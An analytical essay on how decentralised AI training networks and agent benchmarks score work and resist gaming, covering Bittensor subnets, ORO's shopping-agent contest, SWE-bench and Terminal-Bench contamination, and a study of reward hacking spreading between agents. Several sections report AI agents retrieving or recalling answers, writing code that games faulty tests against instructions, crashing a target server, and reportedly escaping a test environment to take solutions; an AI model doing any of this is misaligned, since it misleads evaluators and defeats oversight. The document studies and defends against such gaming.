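On Bittensor subnets that train language models, validators have firmer evidence than each other's opinions, because they can measure a model's loss on randomly chosen text. This is the log-loss used in the Kaggle contests, applied to the model's predictions of each next token, so lower is better. Scoring a finished model this way is fairly easy, but working out what each of many anonymous contributors added to it is much harder.

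### Subnet 9 and the unpublished models

Subnet 9 at first avoided the problem by asking each miner for a complete model. Miners trained alone and published their models on Hugging Face. Validators then tested the models on random samples from FineWeb Edu, a collection of web text too large to memorise. Macrocosmos, the company that ran the subnet, reported in *LLM pretraining* (2024) that the owner of the best model received more than 95% of the miners' pay.

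Anybody could download the leading model, change it slightly and resubmit it, so a newer model had to beat an older one's perplexity by at least 0.5%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The best model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a perplexity of 8.593, so a newer model needed to get below about 8.55.

These rules gave the leader a reason to withhold better models. Suppose a miner leads with 8.59 and then trains a model that reaches 8.40. Publishing it would earn her nothing, because she already receives nearly all the pay, and it would give her rivals a better starting point. She does better by waiting until somebody publishes a model at 8.54, responding with one at 8.49, and saving the 8.40 for the next challenge. Macrocosmos describes the ideal strategy as keeping one model at the top of the leaderboard and several better ones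 in reserve, and calls the result a design flaw. It doesn't say how many miners did this.

A leader could also publish a model that rivals couldn't easily improve, by shrinking some of its parameters and enlarging others. This barely changes the model's predictions but makes further training stall or diverge.

In August 2024 Macrocosmos planned to let the 0.5% threshold shrink over time. A leader who held back a better model would then increasingly risk losing first place to a small improvement. But a lower threshold makes it easier to win with a lightly altered copy, and the leader still earns nothing extra by publishing early.

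The contest produced working models, including one with about 770 million parameters that easily beat OpenAI's similarly sized GPT-2 Large. Miners had earned roughly $5 million by then. But much of their training was wasted because the subnet discarded everything except the winning model, as Macrocosmos later acknowledged in *Why IOTA is different*.

### Scoring each contribution to a shared model

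*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scheme built for subnet 3 that pays miners to train a single model together. Anyone can become a miner without approval. Each miner keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different text. At the end of each round, miners upload their proposed changes, and the system combines the best ones into an update that every miner applies.

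The proposed change is called a pseudo-gradient. An ordinary gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss on some text. A pseudo-gradient also shows how to adjust each parameter, but it can summarize many training steps. Miners compress it to send it over an ordinary internet connection.

To judge a pseudo-gradient, Δ, the validator measures the model's loss on random text before and after applying it:

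loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and β is the step size. An upload that lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.994 scores 0.006, and one that raises the loss gets a negative score. Lidin and colleagues set β below the step size used in the real training because one miner's upload is noisier than a combination of many. Larger steps produced more negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

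In the live run, validators could test only five miners per round. Scores also varied so much between rounds that a miner's average would have depended partly on when the validator tested it. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five against one another and feeds the result into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. After enough rounds, the validator can compare miners it never tested together. In a simulation, a miner that trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon outranked one that trained on 400,000, and a miner whose model was three rounds out of date fell in the rankings.

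A cheaper check covers more miners. Each uploads two values from every block of parameters in its copy of the model. A combined update moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, α, so the validator can estimate how many updates separate a miner's copy from its own:

sync score = average difference between the two copies' values / α

Miners fail if the result is above 3, or if they upload late, in the wrong format or not at all. Each failure multiplies part of their score by 0.75, so five in a row cut that part to less than a quarter of its value. Passing shows only that a miner has applied the public updates, which takes far less computing than training does.

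### Telling a trainer from a copier

Miners' uploads are public, so a miner can skip training, download another miner's pseudo-gradient and submit it before the deadline. A miner can also register two accounts and upload the same file from both. The loss score can't detect either trick, because a copy lowers the loss as much as the original.

Gauntlet's defence is to assign each account its own text in every round. Training on a piece of text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other text. In a Kaggle contest this effect is a nuisance, since it makes training scores look too good, but here it is evidence that the miner did the work. The validator calculates the loss score twice, on the assigned text and on random text, and keeps a running average of which is higher:

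new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

The sign is +1 if the upload helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. A miner's final score is μ multiplied by its rating.

Suppose a copier submits a trainer's upload in two successive rounds:

| | Score on own assigned text | Score on random text | Sign |
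|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer, round 1 | 0.010 | 0.006 | +1 |
| Copier, round 1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | −1 |
| Trainer, round 2 | 0.009 | 0.005 | +1 |
| Copier, round 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | +1 |

The trainer's assigned text has no special connection to the copier's account, so the copier's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. If γ is 0.9 and both start with a μ of 0, the trainer has 0.19 after two rounds and the copier has 0.01. If the trainer's sign is positive 90% of the time, its μ eventually settles around 0.8, while the copier's stays around 0. If both have a rating of 30, the trainer's final score is about 24 and the copier's is about 0.

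The copier's μ would still fluctuate, typically by about 0.23 either way, so the copier would sometimes earn money. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the fluctuation to about 0.07, but the validator then takes longer to detect when an honest miner starts copying.

The formula also doesn't take into account how much more an upload helps on the assigned text. A copier could download a good pseudo-gradient, train it a little on their own assigned text, and perhaps pass with a fraction of the computing. Someone with two accounts could do even better by training one update on both accounts' assigned text and uploading it twice. A miner who had time to process extra text anyway could use the second account's text, and collect a second payment for almost no extra computing. Comparing the files would catch identical uploads, but not ones with small random changes.

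### Squared payments

Gauntlet pays miners in proportion to the square of how far they are above the lowest score:

share of pay = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all miners

Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that a miner with ten GPUs (the processors used for training) would run one strong account instead of ten weak ones. If an account's margin over the lowest score rose in proportion to its hardware, one account with ten GPUs would have a claim of 10², or 100, while ten accounts with one GPU each would have a combined claim of 10.

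But a rating based on rank may not rise in proportion to hardware. Ignoring registration costs, a single account earns more than *n* small ones only if its margin over the lowest score is more than √n times each of theirs. For ten accounts, that is about 3.2 times. If using ten GPUs on one account only doubles the margin, that account has a claim of 4, compared with a combined 10 for ten small accounts, so splitting pays 2.5 times as much.

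Subtracting the lowest score can also help a copier. If a trainer scores 24, a copier 0 and a saboteur −6, subtracting −6 from each score and squaring the results gives 900, 36 and 0. The copier then receives about 4% of the pay, only because the saboteur scored lower.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first full run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. About 200 GPUs took part, and each round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*. The system combined the uploads of the 15 highest-scoring miners with equal weight. Lower-scoring miners could still earn something, but the system didn't use their uploads to train the model.

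Lidin and colleagues compared the result with a model they trained in the conventional way, using the standard AdamW method with 15 workers and the same number of rounds:

| Test | Gauntlet | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

The two models were equally good, but the comparison doesn't show that Gauntlet was equally efficient. The AdamW model trained on 120 billion tokens. Gauntlet's miners decided how much text to process, and Lidin and colleagues estimate that they processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens in total. The shared model learned faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments encouraged miners to process more text or tune their settings.

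Learn Bittensor reports that a miner discovered on Christmas Day that uploading pseudo-gradients with huge values could disrupt the entire subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. In the version Lidin and colleagues describe, the system scales all uploads to the same size before combining them, so no miner can dominate. Learn Bittensor also describes miners who copied uploads, and others who got a good rating and then switched off their machines, but it doesn't say how common this was or how much they made from it. The checks for late and missing uploads should catch an idle miner quickly, because they always cover the current top 15 miners.

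Lidin and colleagues admit that a harmful upload can still do damage before the miner's score falls, and that some harmful behaviour may escape the checks altogether. For example, an update could improve predictions on ordinary text while teaching the model to respond in a particular way to a rare phrase. A loss test on random text would almost never include that phrase. The scheme also relies on the validator with the most stake, which publishes the list of the top 15 and the copy of the model that newcomers download. Yuma Consensus governs only pay, so it doesn't protect against bad choices by that validator.

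### Covenant-72B

The team behind subnet 3, by then called Covenant AI, next used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text. Each miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Miners trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging uploads compressed more than 146-fold.

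| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 63.3% |

LLaMA-2 and K2 were trained in conventional data centres, while INTELLECT-1 was trained by approved contributors over the internet. Covenant-72B is about as good as LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, although Meta used nearly twice as much text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a meaningful win for distributed training but a long way from the frontier. He estimates that its training used about 160 chips at a time, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

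The larger run changed some of the checks. An upload that helps more on random text than on the miner's assigned text now earns a negative score. But different miners' assigned texts may now overlap, so a copier passes this test more often if it copies from a miner with some of the same text. The system also scales uploads relative to their median size, again to stop a huge one from dominating.

On average, 24.4 miners uploaded something in each round and the system used 16.9 of the uploads. It had room for 20, so the checks were probably rejecting uploads that would have fit. Lidin and colleagues say the checks filter out work that looks poor or copied, but they don't say how much of each they found. The model's quality is good evidence that enough useful work passed the checks, but weaker evidence that every paid miner did its own training, because a duplicate of a good upload does little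 harm to the model.

They also count 70 participants and call this a lower bound, because an account number on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can hold several numbers, so the true figure could be lower.

*Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the run, says the team couldn't measure exactly how much text miners processed. When the team noticed that miners had become faster, it shortened the time allowed for each round. This made the run more efficient, but it meant that miners who found a way to work faster would soon need the extra speed just to process the same amount of text. The validator also sometimes ran out of memory, which could put honest miners out of step with the shared model and expose them to penalties for a fault that wasn't theirs. Covenant AI says it revised the rewards to reduce synchronisation problems.

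### Recomputing a miner's work

In June 2025, Macrocosmos replaced subnet 9's contest with a scheme that checks miners' work directly instead of measuring its effect on the loss. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scheme divides one model between miners, each of which handles only a few layers and so needs less memory. A central program, the orchestrator, directs the miners. They earn a fixed amount for each backward pass, the step in which a miner works out how its layers should change.

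A validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its training and compares the two sets of outputs by cosine similarity. The miner doesn't know when it is being monitored. Its pay depends on the passes it completed correctly during monitoring, and each score expires after a fixed time. A miner that faked half its work at random would therefore lose about half its pay on average. The scheme avoids the very large fines that occasional audits of labelling work would need, because unmonitored work earns nothing by itself.

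Recomputation blocks copying and most other shortcuts, but it also prevents miners from improving the training method. If a miner uses a better learning rate, its outputs no longer match the validator's and it fails the check. Under Gauntlet, the same change would raise its rating. Quinque and colleagues accept that their design "does not give power to the miner to innovate", though miners can still earn more by using faster hardware.

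Checking also takes a lot of computation, because validators have to repeat the training they check. In simulations, miners had to synchronise their full models several times an hour for pay to stay reasonably stable when scores counted for no more than ten hours.

Some cheating could still get through. The validator accepts outputs that are similar but not identical, so a miner might save money by using less precise arithmetic. Miners also merge their results in pairs, with each pair in a layer responsible for one section of the parameters, so a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. Quinque and colleagues argue that this prevents collusion because miners know only their own sections, but somebody with ten of the 50 accounts in a layer could combine what those accounts know. Of the 1,225 sections, 45 (nearly 4%) would have no honest miner to object.

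A planned addition called CLASP would bring loss back into the scoring. It sends each piece of text through a random series of miners and is meant to identify those that tend to be on routes with high losses. Quinque and colleagues tested it only in a toy simulation with 25 miners and left it out of the first release.

### Subnet 3 returns to a single winner

Subnet 3 burned half of the miners' pay during the 72-billion-parameter run, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. Covenant AI then started a winner-takes-all contest called Crusades, in which about 95% of the pay was burned and the rest went to the top miner. If the team detected gaming, all of it was burned. Miners "broke" the first version within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, and the team had to launch another.

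After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Jacob Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, he calls the old scheme "limited" because it forced everyone onto the same hardware and left them little to optimise. Gauntlet let miners choose their own data and settings, but his criticism fits the larger run, where miners needed eight B200s or similar hardware to keep up.

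Teutonic pays everything to the owner of the best current model, the "king". Miners can train a challenger however they like, provided it keeps the same architecture. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the evaluator runs both models on the same text and estimates a cautious lower limit for the challenger's average improvement in loss. The challenger wins only if this limit is above 0.0015. The significance level is 0.001, so if all 2,163 challengers in the main contest had been exactly at the threshold, about two would have won by luck.

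The contest crowned 203 kings in 70 days between June and August 2026, about one every eight hours. Its best model, with only 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But miners chose their own training data, and Dendrite Holdings documents no check for test questions in it.

The rapid turnover doesn't show that Teutonic has solved subnet 9's hoarding problem. Miners may have published improvements immediately because a rival could overtake them within hours, but a miner with a large improvement could also have released it in small pieces to stay king for longer. Not every new king was an improvement, either. Dendrite Holdings considers the 191st king the best, although another 12 followed it. The operators adjusted the mix of test text as the models improved, so a later king may have beaten its predecessor on the current mix but been a worse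 model overall.

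## AI agents that look up or memorise the answers

Teutonic pays for a trained model. Other contests pay for an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. The agent's author may store the answers in its code. The model may also look up the answers, or remember them from its training, without the author requesting or noticing it. The threat of an account ban may deter an author from storing answers, but it does not deter the model from looking them up or recalling them.

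### Shopping agents that did not shop

ORO runs subnet 15 on Bittensor, where miners submit agents that buy things in a simulated online shop. ORO reports receiving more than 2,000 entries in the first five weeks and paying over $100,000 to the best miners.

The contest first used *ShoppingBench*, a benchmark by Wang, Xiao and colleagues from Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. It centres on requests that are harder than finding one product, such as using a voucher or finding a shop that sells several items. ORO published the problems, so miners could practise on them.

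Within weeks, most of the leading agents were matching each request to a stored product number instead of shopping, and they scored over 90%, according to Schilbe in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*. In place of reasoning, they wrote only "Processing." At first the answers were in plain text in the submitted code. When ORO began to scan for them, some miners encoded the product numbers with a simple cipher, and others planted words from the benchmark in their agents' instructions. ORO added filters for disguised numbers, resubmitted code and planted words, but the filters didn't keep up with the miners. Schilbe doesn't blame the miners, because ORO had in effect asked them for the highest score. The article gives no figure for what the hard-coded agents earned.

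### Hidden problems and a reasoning judge

ORO then split the contest into a qualifying round on public problems and a daily race on hidden ones, where stored answers would be useless.

To enter the race, an agent needed about 90% of the previous winner's score, so a win with 60% set the threshold at 54%. This saves ORO from racing weak agents, but it doesn't stop agents that memorise answers, which score highest on public problems. According to ORO's *Changelog*, the company raised the requirement to 97.5%, then returned it to 90% because the higher threshold excluded too many competitive agents.

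ORO also added a language model to judge each agent's reasoning and multiply the agent's score by a number between 0.3 and 1. A hard-coded agent with 90% of the answers and the lowest mark for reasoning would end up with 27%. But model judges have weaknesses too, and this one read text written by the participant's agent. ORO later gave the judge a verified record of the calls each agent had made. It also removed two of the judge models because a bias of about 25 to 29 points had made an agent's rank depend on when its owner submitted it.

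The evidence that the redesign worked is ORO's own account of the first three races. Schilbe reports that agents with good qualifying scores also did well on the hidden problems, but gives no scores. ORO also removed hard-coded agents during the races, so the remaining agents might have performed consistently on the qualifying and hidden problems even if the hidden problems had not exposed any hard-coding.

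### What ORO changed after the first races

In the fourth race, cheating agents used a new disguise that the filters didn't cover. A later update made hidden problems from recent races "much less likely" to come up again, which means that some had been recurring. Until another update changed this, details of a race were public while it was running, so miners could copy the leaders' strategies.

Luck was a problem too. An agent that solves 55% of problems in the long run will typically score about 9 percentage points above or below that in a race of 30 problems. The luckiest of several similar agents would win the race and also set the next threshold too high. ORO doubled the number of problems to 60, which reduces the typical error to about 6 points. It later began to choose the top agent by its average over three races, or 180 problems, which reduces the error to under 4 points. Accuracy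 matters because the top agent receives nearly all the money, about 93% in an example race in ORO's *FAQ*.

ORO now rejects any agent that contains stored task answers and automatically bans the account that submitted it. People also used to review the code of every qualifying agent, but ORO ended these reviews on 27 September 2026 and now relies on checks at submission.

By then ORO had also replaced ShoppingBench with its own simulation, in which an item may sell out while the agent is shopping. ORO's *Architecture* describes a grader that passes or fails each order using the simulation's record of what happened. It treats the agent's own output as untrusted and gives no marks for reasoning. This is a sounder basis for paying people, because an agent can fake an explanation more easily than a correct order. Miners also see only a general reason for each failure, which makes it harder for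 them to work out what the grader checks.

Some miners avoided the intended work without storing any answers. ORO's *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* describes agents in which a fixed search program did the shopping and the language model only sorted or narrated the results. Such a program might serve a customer well, but ORO also wanted records of models making decisions, which it could use as training data. It filtered out the unsuitable records and trained a small model on the rest, raising the model's success rate from 18.0% to 42.7%. The contest had therefore produced some useful work, though this gives little indication of how many miners were paid for gaming it.

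### Handling reports of an exploit

ORO's operators found the cheating themselves, but on other subnets an outsider may report it first. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator on Bittensor, proposed a common procedure in Crucible Labs' *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*:

1. Whoever reports an exploit must supply data or other clear evidence.
2. The subnet's owner investigates. If the report is right, the owner acknowledges it publicly and closes the subnet to new registrations.
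3. While registration is closed, nobody on the subnet is paid, including the owner.
4. The owner fixes the problem, documents the exploit and the fix, and reopens registration.

If the owner dismisses a well-supported report and keeps registration open, Crucible withdraws its voting weight from the subnet. It considers restoring the weight only after the owner acknowledges the problem, investigates it and shares the findings.

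The threat is necessary because an owner who admits to an exploit loses income immediately. But the threat seems to date from before Bittensor stopped letting validators vote on subnets' rewards, so a validator now has less power to punish an owner. Stopping all payments also hurts honest miners, who may have spent money on computing, so a miner who discovers an exploit might prefer to keep quiet or to use it.

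### Comparing code with the published fix

Leaderboards for coding agents have a similar problem with public answers. In SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, an agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and tries to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. But the project's programmers have already fixed the bug, and anyone can read their solution online.

In November 2025 a member of the SWE-bench team checked whether entrants were copying these solutions. A program removed the comments from each submission, ignored files that the official fix hadn't changed, and checked whether the rest contained every changed block of the official fix, word for word. On SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems, an average of 6.7% of each entry's answers matched, and no normal entry exceeded 13%. On the full set of 2,294 problems, the average was 2.45%.

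One entry, Honeycomb, matched the official solutions 78.7% of the time on Verified, but its file contained 2,236 answers instead of 500. Among the 500 that counted, only 16 matched, or 3.2%. The extra answers were probably official solutions included by accident. The team concluded that this was a mistake, not cheating, and now plans to question any entrant with a match rate above 20%.

This check is easy to run on every entry, but it finds only nearly exact copies. If an agent reads the official fix and renames one variable in the changed code, its answer doesn't match. Someone who copied 15% of the answers exactly would also stay below the threshold. The results are good evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't measure how many agents had seen the answers.

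### Terminal-Bench's rules for entrants and models

Terminal-Bench tests agents with internet access on command-line tasks. In 2026 its organisers announced rules that distinguish cheating by entrants from reward hacking by models. An entrant cheats by altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or by giving the agent information about specific tasks. A model reward hacks when it passes a task through a loophole, most often by finding the solution online. The organisers remove a cheating entry from the leaderboard, but an entry whose model reward hacks loses only its score on that attempt.

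The announcement names several cases. OpenBlock, which makes the agent OB-1, had stored encrypted solutions in its program. It lost its place and apologised publicly. QuantFlow had uploaded the test files with its agent. It called this an accident, and the organisers invited it to resubmit. An agent from ForgeCode sometimes copied a solution from the internet into its notes before starting work. The organisers treated this as reward hacking and set the scores for those attempts to zero.

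A rival helped to expose OB-1, which was in first place on 13 March. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) describes using a competing agent to inspect recent entries, including OB-1. OpenBlock's key files later disappeared from the internet, but an archived copy survived. Monk Z had an obvious interest in the result, but the organisers' decision and the apology support the main finding.

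Entrants must now supply a full log of the agent's work for every attempt that passed. simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, counted 10,947 attempts in 27 entries. There are too many logs to read by hand, so the organisers have another AI agent examine them, and entrants can challenge its findings. The organisers also promised to publish this judge so that entrants can check their own logs first. This would help honest entrants avoid surprises, but a dishonest one could use the judge to practise cheating until it no longer detects it.

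A score of zero is also a weak penalty. Suppose an agent would solve a difficult task honestly 30% of the time, while looking up the solution always works unless the judge catches it, which happens 60% of the time. Looking it up then earns the point 40% of the time. The developer has a reason to stop the agent from looking up solutions only if the judge catches more than 70% of attempts.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

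A log doesn't help much if the model has already memorised the answer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

One reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

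The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code, and others required features that the problem description left out.

These faults make memorisation more valuable. About 82 of the 138 problems were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If an agent could pass those only by knowing the original fix, an agent that didn't know the fixes could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A developer could then gain as much from a model that remembered the fixes as from one that programmed better. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that any developer trained on the answers deliberately. The code is so widely available that a company would have to work to keep it out of its training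 data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. That July, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have been passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass.

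### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can copy another's trick. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

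Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a file, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

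Vaid traced the difference between the 44% in the first row and the 7% for agents working alone to one sentence in the instructions. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated. This matters for contests because organisers have to tell participants how the scoring works.

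Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. The file they saw contained a method that worked on the test. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the researchers added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

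Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't label the cheat, but 82% did when the file called it accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. A fresh agent that inherited only an earlier agent's notes was hardly affected.

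Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. None of the submissions had labels. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

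These percentages don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But the experiments are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. Vaid advises organisers to label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Contests that publish winning code, as ORO does, have another reason to check it first, because other people's agents may learn from it.

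### What work logs reveal

Logs can show where an answer came from even when the answer looks normal. At the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search old test logs for cheating. They found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on SWE-bench Verified. On an internal test of hacking skills, the figure was at least 4.8%, because agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

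CAISI gave its coding agents internet access so that they could install software, but some used it to look up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, notes that outsiders used SWE-bench's public logs to reassess its leaderboard after somebody discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's stored history.

Looking up answers can also change which agent ranks first. Superconductor, a company that sells tools for coding agents, tested agents on ten pieces of work from its own software. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 attempts and reused it directly in 32 of those. Of the 30 attempts by the model Grok 4.5, 20 were contaminated. When the company removed later versions from the agents' copies of the code, blocked access to the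 site that stored them, and reran the tests, the leading agent fell to eighth place. This is a vendor's own audit, but the agents' logs recorded the searches, which is more convincing evidence than similar code alone.

Log review is fairly cheap if an AI tool reads the logs first and people check the doubtful cases. It can't reliably detect memorised answers, because the log may not show that a fix was memorised. Entrants who run the tests on their own computers could also edit the logs. Organisers could rerun the leading entries themselves. Terminal-Bench lists costs of about $134 to $2,059 for each of the top six entries on its current version, which is affordable for a few winners but expensive for every submission.

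### The cost of hidden and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks hidden takes little effort at first, but the tasks become less secret with each attempt, as with any reused private test set. A capable agent may also attack the system that stores the answers. Rajendhran cites an incident, disclosed by OpenAI and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from the test environment and took the solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

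Fresh tasks protect against both stored and memorised answers, but somebody has to write them and check that the grading is fair. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 existing problems to select 500, yet many faulty tests remained. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. It has also found AI agents can do much of the checking, which should make new tasks cheaper.

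New tasks also make scores harder to compare over time. ORO compares each agent's score with the average for the top half of agents in the same race. This corrects for an easy or difficult set of problems, but if most of the leading agents start using the same trick, the average rises and the trick no longer stands out.

Fresh tasks also do not fix a grader that accepts the wrong result. An agent that passes a hacking test by crashing the server can do the same to a server it has never seen. The organiser has to change the test so that a crash no longer counts as a success.
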